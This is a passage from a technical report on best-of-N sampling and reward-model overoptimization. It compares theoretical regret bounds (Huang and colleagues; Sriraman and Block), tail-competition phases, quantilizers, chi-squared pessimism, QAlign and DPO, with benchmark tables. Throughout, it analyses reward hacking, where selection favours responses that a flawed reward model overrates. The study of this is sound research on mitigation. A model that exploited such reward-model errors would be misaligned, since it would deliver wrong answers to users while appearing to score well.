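Accuracy peaks near N = 45. After that, the score keeps rising while accuracy falls to zero, a pattern called reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it early on in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Testing the reward model on random responses from the base model would hardly reveal the problem, because only one response in a thousand is d.

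### What no method can avoid

Huang and colleagues analyse how much a reward model's errors can cost. They measure its quality by the mean squared error on the base model's own responses:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² under π_ref

In the example, ε² is about 0.001 and ε about 0.03. Regret measures a method's performance as the target's average true reward minus the method's. The method can draw any number of responses and observe each one's score and probability under π_ref, but never its true reward.

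Some regret is unavoidable even with unlimited samples. For example, a reward model might score ten equally likely responses 0 when nine are truly worth 0 and one is worth 0.032. The mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.032², or about 0.0001, so ε is about 0.01. A target that always returns the valuable response has a coverage coefficient C of 10. The scores are identical, so drawing more samples does not help identify that response. Any method must return at least one of the ten with probability 10 per cent or less. If that one is the valuable response, the regret is at least 0.9 × 0.032, or 0.0288.

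Huang and colleagues prove a general version. For any base model, any method and any C from 16 up to the largest value that a target could have, there are a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε² and a target with coefficient at most C for which the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

Apart from the factor of one quarter, this is the largest average error a reward model can have under the target, according to the inequality given earlier. Poor coverage therefore both makes good responses harder to draw and allows the reward model to be more wrong about them.

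### Best-of-N's two losses

For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret. It holds once N is at least a constant times C × log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, it is

C × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The bound comes from comparing the target with best-of-N in three steps:

1. The reward model may underrate the target's responses, by at most √(C × ε²) on average.
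2. Judged by the reward model's scores, best-of-N does at least as well as a rejection sampler that chooses from the same draws. If the sampler caps density ratios at N/log(1/ε), it misses at most C × log(1/ε)/N of the target's probability and accepts nothing only about a fraction ε of the time.
3. The reward model may overrate the responses that best-of-N returns. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the base model does, so the average overrating is at most √(N × ε²).

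Whenever N exceeds C, the loss in step 1 is smaller than the loss in step 3, so two terms remain. Their values for C = 10 and ε = 0.01 are below.

| N | 100 | 277 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from missing good responses | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Loss from overrated responses | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The terms are equal at N ≈ 277, where the bound is about 0.33. (The exact minimum of the sum is 0.31, at N ≈ 439, but the ignored constants matter more than that difference.) At N = 10,000 the bound is vacuous, because regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Best-of-10,000 may still work well on a particular problem, but a mean squared error of 0.0001 doesn't guarantee it.

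The bound of 0.33 is about ten times the unavoidable regret of roughly 0.03, and this ratio grows as reward models improve. With the best N, the bound is on the order of (C × ε² × log(1/ε))^(1/3), so it shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable regret shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the unavoidable regret also falls by a factor of 1,000, but best-of-N's bound falls only by a factor of about 100.

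### Two problems that need different values of N

Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is not due to a loose upper bound. Two small problems, both with ε at most 0.01, show the difficulty for a developer who has chosen N = 50.

In the first problem, one response is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the scores are perfect. The target returns the good response 1 per cent of the time, and the base model only 0.01 per cent of the time. C is just under 2 because the target returns the good response rarely. Best-of-50 returns it about 0.5 per cent of the time, so its regret is 0.005, which a larger N would reduce.

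In the second problem, the base model gives a worthless response 2 per cent of the time. Every other response is worth 0.071, but the reward model scores the worthless one slightly above 0.071. The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.02 × 0.071², or about 0.0001. Best-of-50 still returns the worthless response 64 per cent of the time, so its regret is 0.045 relative to a target that never gives that response, even though C is only 1.02. A smaller N would reduce the regret.

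We can build the same pair of problems for any N. Best-of-N's regret is then about 1/(4N) on the first problem and about 0.6 × √(N × ε²) on the second. The two are similar when N is around ε^(−2/3), where both are of order ε^(2/3). A developer who knows C and ε, but not which problem applies, cannot choose an N that does better than this on both. Similarly, the theorem shows that for every N there is a problem with C below a fixed constant on which best-of-N's regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms.

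Huang and colleagues' construction resembles the graded responses from earlier in the report. No method can find enough of the responses that the target favours with too few draws, but best-of-N with too many draws finds rare responses that the reward model overrates. The next section describes another selection rule, which gives less weight to high scores on rare responses and can reach the unavoidable regret up to a constant.

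The first problem depends on a response whose density ratio, 100, is larger than N. If the uniform coverage coefficient C_∞ is bounded, such responses no longer exist once N exceeds it. Huang and colleagues show that for N of at least C_∞ the regret is then at most, ignoring constants,

exp(−N/C_∞) + √(N × ε²)

The loss from missing good responses now falls exponentially instead of as 1/N, so a developer can stop much earlier. In the earlier right-or-wrong case with p = 0.1, C and C_∞ are both 10. With ε = 0.01 and N = 46, the bound is 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.08, compared with 0.33 before. The second term still grows with N, so best-of-N can still get worse if a developer draws too many samples. The improved bound is useless for the graded responses, where C was 1.14 but C_∞ was 66 million.

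Even with a bound on C_∞, the developer has to know roughly how many samples to draw. Huang and colleagues note that this may be impossible in practice, especially for an individual prompt. They also acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's errors, so the bounds may be too pessimistic.

### Counting wins instead of rewards

Sriraman and Block argue that the analysis measures the wrong things. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses, and often evaluate chat models by how frequently a judge prefers one response to another. Nobody observes a numerical true reward in such cases. Doubling every score also changes the mean squared error, but not the response that best-of-N returns.

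They therefore use two other quantities. The win rate is the probability that a method's response is truly better than a fresh draw from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. The pairwise error, ε_pw, is the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two base-model responses is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement.

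Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so the reward model misorders its output and a random response with probability at most N × ε_pw. Sriraman and Block add the target probability that N draws cannot cover. Ignoring constants, best-of-N's win rate falls short of the target's by at most

N × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw)

They also prove a lower bound for every method. For some problem with pairwise error at most ε_pw, the method's shortfall is at least of the order of the minimum of M × ε_pw + E_M over all M. The proof uses a set of responses that the base model gives with probability ε_pw and the method gives with probability at most 2 × ε_pw. These responses are scored much too low, and the target gives them M times as often as the base model does. With ε_pw = 0.001 and M = 100, the target returns one of them 10 per cent of the time and the method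 at most 0.2 per cent. The proof assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is only approximately true of long texts.

The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a logarithmic factor, so by this measure no method can do much better than best-of-N with the right N. Other methods can't save many samples either, because even with a perfect reward model, some targets whose density ratio never exceeds M take about M draws to match.

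Best-of-N can still get worse with more samples. In the opening example, where the pairwise error is 0.0011, the win rate rises to 0.92 near N = 45 and falls to 0.45 by N = 10,000, worse than a single draw from the base model. For a less accurate reward model that misorders one pair in ten, the first term of the bound exceeds 1 at N = 5, which makes the bound vacuous. The theorem establishes how the loss can grow, but a developer with such a reward model can't use it to predict where performance will peak.

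To compare with a different model, such as a strong commercial one, Sriraman and Block also assume that no response is more than L times as likely under that model as under the base model. The first term of the bound then grows by a factor of L, and they leave open whether this factor is necessary. They consider uniform bounds like this assumption unrealistic for targets, and the assumption seems no more realistic for a strong comparison model.

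### Why the two results don't contradict each other

The theorems are consistent about coverage, but they make different assumptions about errors and measure different losses. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and uses C to summarise coverage in both columns.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
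| Measure of reward-model error | Mean squared error, ε² | Share of misordered pairs, ε_pw |
| Loss from missing good responses | C/N | C/N |
| Loss from overrated responses | √(N × ε²) | N × ε_pw |
| Guarantee for best-of-N with the best N | (C × ε²)^(1/3) | √(C × ε_pw) |
| Unavoidable loss | √(C × ε²) | √(C × ε_pw) |

Suppose C is 10 and both errors are 0.0001. At N = 100, the loss from overrated responses is up to 0.1 in the first analysis and 0.01 in the second. The two become equal only at N = 10,000. A developer can therefore draw more samples in the second analysis before the errors matter. Its best total is 0.06 at N ≈ 316, compared with 0.2 at N = 100 in the first.

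The two losses grow differently because a small mean squared error is compatible with large mistakes on rare responses. If the base model gives a response with probability 1/N, the reward model can overrate it by √N × ε without exceeding the limit on mean squared error. Pairwise error depends on how often mistakes occur, not on their size. In the problem with the worthless response, the mean squared error is 0.0001 but the pairwise error is 0.039, so N × ε_pw is about 2. Sriraman and Block's theorem gives no guarantee for best-of-50 on that problem, and best-of-50 does badly.

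In general, a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small squared error, or vice versa. A reward model that doubles every true reward has zero pairwise error, but its squared error can be arbitrarily large if rewards have no upper limit. Now suppose that 90 per cent of responses have true rewards between 0 and 0.005, and the reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the model misorders at least 20 per cent of pairs. Those mistakes barely lower the average reward, but each one counts fully in a win rate.

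The win-rate guarantee doesn't extend to average reward either. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the regret can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error and the uncovered part of the target are close to zero. A few rare responses may have such high rewards that missing some of them greatly lowers the average, even though they affect very few comparisons.

For right-or-wrong rewards this difference disappears, because the win rate rises and falls with accuracy and C_∞ equals C for the natural target. For other rewards, the choice of measure depends on whether the size of a mistake matters. A clumsy sentence and a command that deletes a user's files may each lose one comparison, so the win rate is a poor guide when some failures are far more harmful than others. When people only say which of two chat responses they prefer, the win rate is a more natural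 measure than a numerical reward that nobody observes.

### A contest between the highest scores

Both analyses consider the worst problem consistent with a given average error, so they can't predict whether best-of-N will decline on a particular problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts instead from the reward-model scores of correct and incorrect responses. Best-of-N succeeds when a correct response in the batch outscores every incorrect one. This depends mainly on the typical scores in each group when there are few draws, and on the upper tails of the two score distributions when there are many.

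Going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. If p is the chance that one sample is correct and w is the chance that the correct response scores higher, accuracy changes by p(1 − p)(2w − 1). As the number of samples grows, whether accuracy approaches 1 or 0 depends on whether correct or incorrect responses have the stronger upper tail of scores. Combining the two conditions gives four phases. The last column assumes that scores in each group are normally distributed.

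| Phase | Going from one sample to two | With very many samples | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Helps | Accuracy approaches 1 | Correct responses have the higher mean and at least as large a spread |
| Delayed improvement | Hurts | Accuracy approaches 1 | Correct responses have the lower mean but the larger spread |
| Reward hacking | Helps | Accuracy approaches 0 | Correct responses have the higher mean but the smaller spread |
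| Steady decline | Hurts | Accuracy approaches 0 | Correct responses have the lower mean and no larger a spread |

The highest of n normally distributed scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A larger σ therefore eventually outweighs any advantage in μ. With subscripts c for correct and w for incorrect, the incorrect group catches up at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

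One reward model's scores for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems had a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Its scores for incorrect answers had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.7. For a single problem with these values, n* would be about 125. On harder problems answered by Pythia-12B, the same reward model's standard deviations were 4.4 for correct answers and 4.5 for incorrect ones, so n* would be far larger than the number of samples anyone could draw.

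Coverage affects which response is selected because it determines how many of the samples are correct. With p = 0.1 and 1,000 draws, about 100 responses are correct and 900 are incorrect. The best of 100 normal scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 900 about 3.2, so the incorrect group has an advantage even when both groups' scores have the same spread.

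Even when more samples help, they reduce failures slowly if the selector is imperfect. Yano and colleagues show that when scores are normally distributed and vary more among correct responses (standard deviation σ_c) than among wrong ones (σ_w), the chance of failure falls only as a power of n, whereas it falls exponentially with a perfect selector. If σ_c is 1.2 times σ_w, taking ten times as many samples cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 2.8, ignoring factors that change more slowly with n.

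To test the theory, they used six reward models to score responses that Brown and colleagues had collected. The data had 10,000 responses per problem for 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in 89 per cent of cases. In 71 per cent, their scores also varied less, which puts those cases in the reward-hacking phase if scores are normally distributed.

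That figure probably overstates the danger. On the grade-school problems, the scores of incorrect responses were more spread out than those of correct responses under all six reward models, but they had longer lower tails than upper tails. Part of the extra spread therefore came from very low scores, which best-of-N never selects. Average accuracy across all problems was still rising at 8,192 samples for each of the four reward models with tabulated results, so for many problems the turning point must lie beyond that number or not exist.

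Yano and colleagues also turn the formula for n* into a stopping rule that needs no correct answers:

1. Draw at least 32 responses and fit two overlapping normal distributions to their scores.
2. Treat the distribution with the higher mean as the correct responses.
3. If the other distribution has the larger spread, estimate n*, and stop once the number of draws has reached it.
4. Otherwise continue up to the planned budget. In either case, return the highest-scoring response drawn.

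The rule can stop too early when incorrect responses have the higher mean but the smaller spread, because more samples would then help. This was true of 1.4 per cent of cases. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point reduces that share to 0.4 per cent, but the rule can then prevent reward hacking in 57 per cent of cases, down from 71 per cent.

The table shows accuracy for a budget of 8,192 samples, with and without the stopping rule. For "hacking cases", where reward hacking occurred, it also shows accuracy at 32 samples for comparison.

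| Reward model | All cases, full budget | All cases, stopping rule | Hacking cases, 32 samples | Hacking cases, full budget | Hacking cases, stopping rule | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
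| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves between a fifth and a third of the samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but on the hacking cases it recovers less than half of the accuracy lost after the first 32 samples. Always stopping at 32 would avoid that loss but would lower overall accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, because other problems continue to benefit from more samples.

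## Which selection rules hold up as N grows?

Stopping best-of-N early helps only if the developer knows roughly where accuracy will peak. Selection from N draws can multiply a response's probability by at most N, so each extra draw also allows a larger increase in the probability of rare, overrated responses. The alternative is to set a fixed limit on how far the output distribution may move from the base model's, and use the N draws only to approximate the limited distribution. Once N is large enough, further draws change little.

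### A random response from the top

Sriraman and Block propose the simplest rule of this kind, which is to draw N responses, rank them by score, breaking ties at random, and return a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. The developer chooses M separately from N.

In the previous section's example, b and c are correct and score 0.99, a is wrong and scores 0, and d, which appears once in a thousand draws, is wrong but scores 1. The table gives the chance of returning a correct response.

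| Rule | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Top N/10 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Top N/100 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top N/1,000 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0 |

With M = 10, the rule approaches sampling from the best-scoring tenth of the base model's distribution, which consists of b, c and d. Response d makes up 1 per cent of that tenth however many responses we draw. With M = 1,000, the best-scoring thousandth is d alone, so the rule fails almost as badly as best-of-N. The developer still has to choose M well, but no longer has to worry about N.

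The rule solves an optimisation problem. If R_max is the highest possible score, the limiting distribution maximises

average score − R_max × E_M(π ‖ π_ref)

Each unit of probability above M times a response's base probability incurs a penalty of R_max and gains at most R_max in reward, so exceeding this cap never helps. The best distribution under the cap gives the highest-scoring responses M times their base probability until the total reaches 1, which covers exactly the top 1/M of the base distribution.

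Sriraman and Block prove that the rule's win rate falls short of the target's by at most, ignoring constants,

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + M × ε_pw + 1/N

This bound multiplies the reward model's pairwise error ε_pw by M, instead of by N as in the best-of-N bound. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. They still expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever a developer doesn't need this protection, because M takes as much tuning as N.

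### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the same distribution in 2015 under the name "quantilizer". She was concerned with software agents whose utility function omits something their operators care about. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

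A quantilizer ranks actions by utility and picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. If the base distribution is π_ref and the utility is the reward model's score, it returns each response in the top share with probability

π_ref(y)/q

and every other response with probability 0. For q = 1/M this is M × π_ref(y), which is the distribution that the top-N/M rule approaches.

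The cap limits harm even when we don't know what the utility function omits. If the base distribution does a certain kind of harm with probability h, the quantilizer does it with probability at most h/q. In the example, the base model returns d 0.1 per cent of the time, and with q = 0.1 the quantilizer returns it 1 per cent of the time. Once h reaches q, the bound no longer limits harm. If one base-model response in a hundred is harmful, all the responses from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may be harmful.

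### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' rule uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Its strength parameter is β, and relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the number λ for which the average of relu((r̂ − λ)/β) over these draws is 1.
3. Give every response the weight w = relu((r̂ − λ)/β), which serves as its density ratio.
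4. Draw up to N more responses and accept each with probability w/M, where M = (R_max − λ)/β. Return the first one accepted, or one further random draw if none is.

λ is a threshold. The rule never accepts a response that scores below it, and the average amount by which draws exceed it, counting the others as zero, has to equal β. To find λ, sort the scores. If the k highest scores are the ones above the threshold, λ is their sum minus Nβ, divided by k, and only one value of λ is consistent with its own k.

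With β = 0.05 in the example, λ is 0.49 for large N. Response a then has weight 0, b and c each have weight 10.0, and d has weight 10.2, only 2 per cent more than b because it scores only 0.01 higher. The rule is right 99 per cent of the time and accepts about one draw in ten. With a much smaller β, the same difference in score has a larger effect on the weights. At β = 0.0001, λ rises to 0.989, d has weight 109 against 9 for b and c, and accuracy falls to 89 per cent.

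The distribution that these weights define maximises

average score − β × ½(C_π − 1)

where C_π is the average density ratio of the chosen distribution π relative to the base model. The penalty is half the chi-squared divergence, which developers can also use in training.

It suits a reward model with a small mean squared error ε² because it grows faster than the damage such errors can do. Under π, the reward model overrates responses by at most √(C_π × ε²) on average, and this is never more than ½β × C_π + ε²/(2β). The penalty has already charged for the first part, so overrating can cost at most ε²/(2β) beyond it. Adding what the target loses to underrating and to the penalty gives the bound that Huang and colleagues prove, again ignoring constants:

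√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

C is the coverage coefficient of the target. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and keeps the regret within a constant factor of the unavoidable regret. In the previous section's example, where C = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.003 and the terms sum to 0.095, compared with 0.33 for best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

The bound holds for every N above roughly (R_max/β) × log(R_max/(β × ε)), which is about 3,300 draws here. At that N, the bound for best-of-N is 0.59. Huang and colleagues call this property "scaling-monotonic". The guarantee never gets worse as N grows, but accuracy can still fall if it starts out better than the bound. They also prove that any method needs on the order of 1/ε draws to reach the unavoidable regret on every problem, so the larger budget isn't a defect of this rule. However, the best β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely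 know.

### Why the penalty on KL divergence needs more draws

Scores are never negative, so setting λ to −β would make the average weight at least 1. The true λ is therefore at least −β, and no weight can exceed

R_max/β + 1

A penalty on KL divergence instead gives weights proportional to exp(r̂/β). Suppose one response has a score of 1 and a base probability of one in a billion, everything else scores 0, and β is 0.05. Under the chi-squared penalty, the response has a density ratio of 21, so the rule almost never returns it. Under the KL penalty, the ratio is about 330 million, and the ideal distribution returns the response about a third of the time. Approximating that distribution by choosing among independent draws requires hundreds of millions of draws. In the worst case, the required number grows as exp(R_max/β).

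The exponential also gives a lot of weight to a rare high score. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, on some problems, no choice of β gives the KL-regularised distribution the guarantee above.

### Scores or ranks

Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule can do much worse than theirs when success is measured by win rate. For any factor, however large, there is a problem with a small pairwise error where the chi-squared rule's shortfall in win rate, even with the best β, is at least that many times the shortfall of the top-N/M distribution with the best M.

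This can happen if we change the example so that the reward model scores b and c at 0.01 instead of 0.99. The ranking is the same, so the top-N/10 rule is still right 99 per cent of the time in the limit, but the chi-squared rule can't exceed 50 per cent for any β. With λ at 0, b and c together have a weight of 0.099 × 0.01 and d has 0.001 × 1, which are nearly equal. Raising λ favours d, and lowering it gives weight to a. Compared with a target that is always right, the chi-squared rule's shortfall is about 50 times that of the top-N/10 rule. If d were rarer and the scores of b and c lower in proportion, this ratio could be as large as we like.

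This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem. The reward model's root-mean-square error is now 0.31, and the theorem promises nothing useful at that level.

When the scores are accurate, using their sizes helps a developer who has to use one setting for many prompts. Suppose that half of the responses to an easy prompt are correct, but only 1 per cent of the responses to a hard one are. Suppose also that on both prompts a wrong response like d appears once in a thousand draws and scores 1, while correct responses score 0.99. The hard prompt calls for M of about 100. The top-N/100 rule then returns the wrong response 10 per cent of the time on both prompts. The chi-squared rule with β = 0.005 returns it 9 per cent of the time on the hard prompt but only 0.4 per cent on the easy one, where so many responses score well that the threshold rises to 0.98 and no response gets a large weight.

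### What happened on real models

Huang and colleagues compared their rule with best-of-N on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They used base models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, generated 20,000 responses per prompt, and repeatedly drew subsamples from those responses. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 (2¹³) draws.

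| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

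The margins of error are about 1 on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other two, so the only clear difference between the rules is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model. There the pessimistic rule avoided the loss that best-of-N caused. Its own gain of 0.9 is within the margin of error, so using 8,192 draws was practically no better than using one. With the largest reward model, best-of-N was slightly ahead on GSM8K.

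The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the table uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block interpret these experiments as showing that best-of-N with a well-chosen N was mostly either more accurate or needed fewer samples. Huang and colleagues suspect that their rule gains so little because, with right-or-wrong answers, C and C_∞ coincide and best-of-N is already close to optimal. They expect a larger difference for finer measures, such as whether the whole proof is correct, but leave that test to later work.

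### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). A β near 0 gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives a random draw from the base model. As n grows with β fixed, the output approaches the KL-regularised distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

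sinh²(1/(2β))/n

Bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes 14 draws at β = 0.5 and about 1.2 billion at β = 0.05. The number rises so sharply because sinh²(1/(2β)) is close to ¼ × exp(1/β) when β is small.

Soft best-of-n converges to a fixed distribution, but that distribution can still favour overrated responses. With the original scores and β = 0.05, its limit in the example is 98.8 per cent correct. With b and c at 0.01, no β raises the limit above about 10 per cent, the accuracy of a single draw.

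For each prompt, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is, much as Pareto smoothing does for importance weights, and uses the estimate to pick a penalty between KL and chi-squared. It reports better results than fixed rules of either kind on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

### QAlign

The rules so far all choose among independent draws. QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduce, also aims at the KL-regularised distribution but builds each new response from the last:

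1. Start with a response from the base model.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that position, and have the model write the rest again.
3. Replace the old response with the new one with probability exp((new score − old score)/β) × (old length/new length), or with certainty if this exceeds 1.
4. Repeat for as long as the budget lasts, then return the most common answer among the responses visited.

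For open-ended tasks, the last step returns the response most similar to the others. The sequence of responses is a Markov chain (each step depends only on the current response), and in the long run each response appears as often as it would under the KL-regularised distribution. The procedure doesn't use response probabilities, so it also works with models that developers can access only through a text interface.

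The chain can keep a promising opening, so it may reach responses that the base model rarely writes from scratch. But successive responses share text, which slows exploration. A rare response is still hard to find if no intermediate response scores better than the starting point.

Faria and Smith also calculate, for normally distributed scores, which β would make the KL-regularised distribution resemble best-of-n. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, this β is about 0.42 at n = 100 and 0.27 at n = 10,000. Increasing n in best-of-n therefore has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, while QAlign's penalty stays at the strength the developer set.

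With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for the task, QAlign raised accuracy relative to a single response by 35 per cent on GSM8K and by 98 per cent on GSM-Symbolic, which contains reworked GSM8K problems. With a general reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the average gain over five test sets was 57 per cent. QAlign beat best-of-n and two kinds of majority voting, and unlike best-of-n it didn't get worse with more compute. Some of its advantage over best-of-n may come from its final vote, since best-of-n returns a single top-scoring response.

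### Lowering the scores of unusual responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the chi-squared rule is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses, even those the reward model scores accurately. Their method, caution, corrects the scores instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base model. The network's error on a new response indicates how unfamiliar that response is. Caution subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's score, then chooses the response with the highest corrected score.

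They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, and trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best N and at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best N | BIG-Bench Hard: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
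| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. The choice of features matters there, because when the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9 per cent, whatever the strength of the penalty. On the other two sets, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model. How familiar a response looked was a better guide to correctness than OASST's scores, so these results are stronger evidence that the scores were poor than that caution repairs them well.

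Caution also does not cap density ratios. It is best-of-N with a different score, so a rare response would still be selected at large enough N if it looked familiar to the predictor and the reward model overrated it. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent.

### Changing the proposal

A selection rule can only return one of the N sampled responses. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) therefore treats pass@N as an upper limit on best-of-N with any reward model, and the same limit applies to other rules that choose among N samples. Learning a better way to compare responses doesn't remove this limit. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) don't use a given reward model. They learn from data how to compare pairs of responses, then run a tournament among the candidates. Their theory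 still assumes that the base model is fairly good.

The remaining option is to change the proposal. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) does this without training, through in-context learning, a language model's tendency to follow examples in its prompt. For each new query, the method retrieves high-reward examples of similar tasks, has the base model rewrite them in the format and style the task requires, and adds them to the prompt. Best-of-N then chooses among responses to this longer prompt. On safety and mathematics tests, the paper reports better results at the same N, and the same results with a smaller N.

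If examples in the prompt raised the probability of a rare correct response from 0.001 to 0.02, a developer would need 114 draws instead of about 2,300 for a 90 per cent chance of drawing it at least once. But someone has to supply the high-reward examples, and the caps in this section would then limit movement from the new proposal rather than the original base model. The developer would also have to measure the reward model's error again, because it could be small on the old responses but large on the new ones.

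## What coverage does training on fixed preference data need?

Developers can also use preferences to train the model itself, often with a fixed dataset of response pairs that people or another model have already compared. Nobody judges new responses during such training, so the result depends on how well the dataset covers the responses the trained model will give.

### Learning from logged decisions

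Theorists first studied this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a log of past decisions, such as a hospital's records of treatments and outcomes. The policy that made those decisions is the proposal. A concentrability coefficient compares how often another policy would take each action in each situation with how often the proposal did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces these coefficients to work by Munos and Szepesvári in 2008. If a whole response counts as one action, concentrability coefficients are the coverage coefficients from earlier in the report, based on either the largest or the average density ratio.

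The survey also reports a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that a log of size proportional to C*/ε² is enough to learn a policy within ε of the best, where C* is the largest ratio for the best policy. If C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the logged policy.

A finite C* is enough only if the algorithm is cautious about responses with few ratings. Suppose that in the four-response example we have ratings for 1,000 draws from the base model, including 90 of b and one of d. The true quality of b is 0.8 and that of d is 0.5, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. In that case, d's single rating is higher than b's average 16 per cent of the time. With a hundred rare responses like d, an algorithm that picks the highest average would almost certainly pick one of them.

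The remedy is pessimism, which lowers each estimate by a margin that reflects its uncertainty. With a margin of three standard errors, the algorithm picks one of the hundred rare responses only about 1 per cent of the time.

Pessimism reduces the coverage the data needs. The amount of data required then grows only with the coefficient of the policy we want to match (single-policy concentrability), whereas without pessimism it generally grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the algorithm might choose (all-policy concentrability). In the example, the coefficient is 1,000 for always returning d and 11 for always returning b, so an algorithm without pessimism may need enough data to judge d even when b is the right answer.

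### Direct preference optimisation

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to score highly on it, with a KL penalty of strength β.

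Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), as the report's first section explained. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

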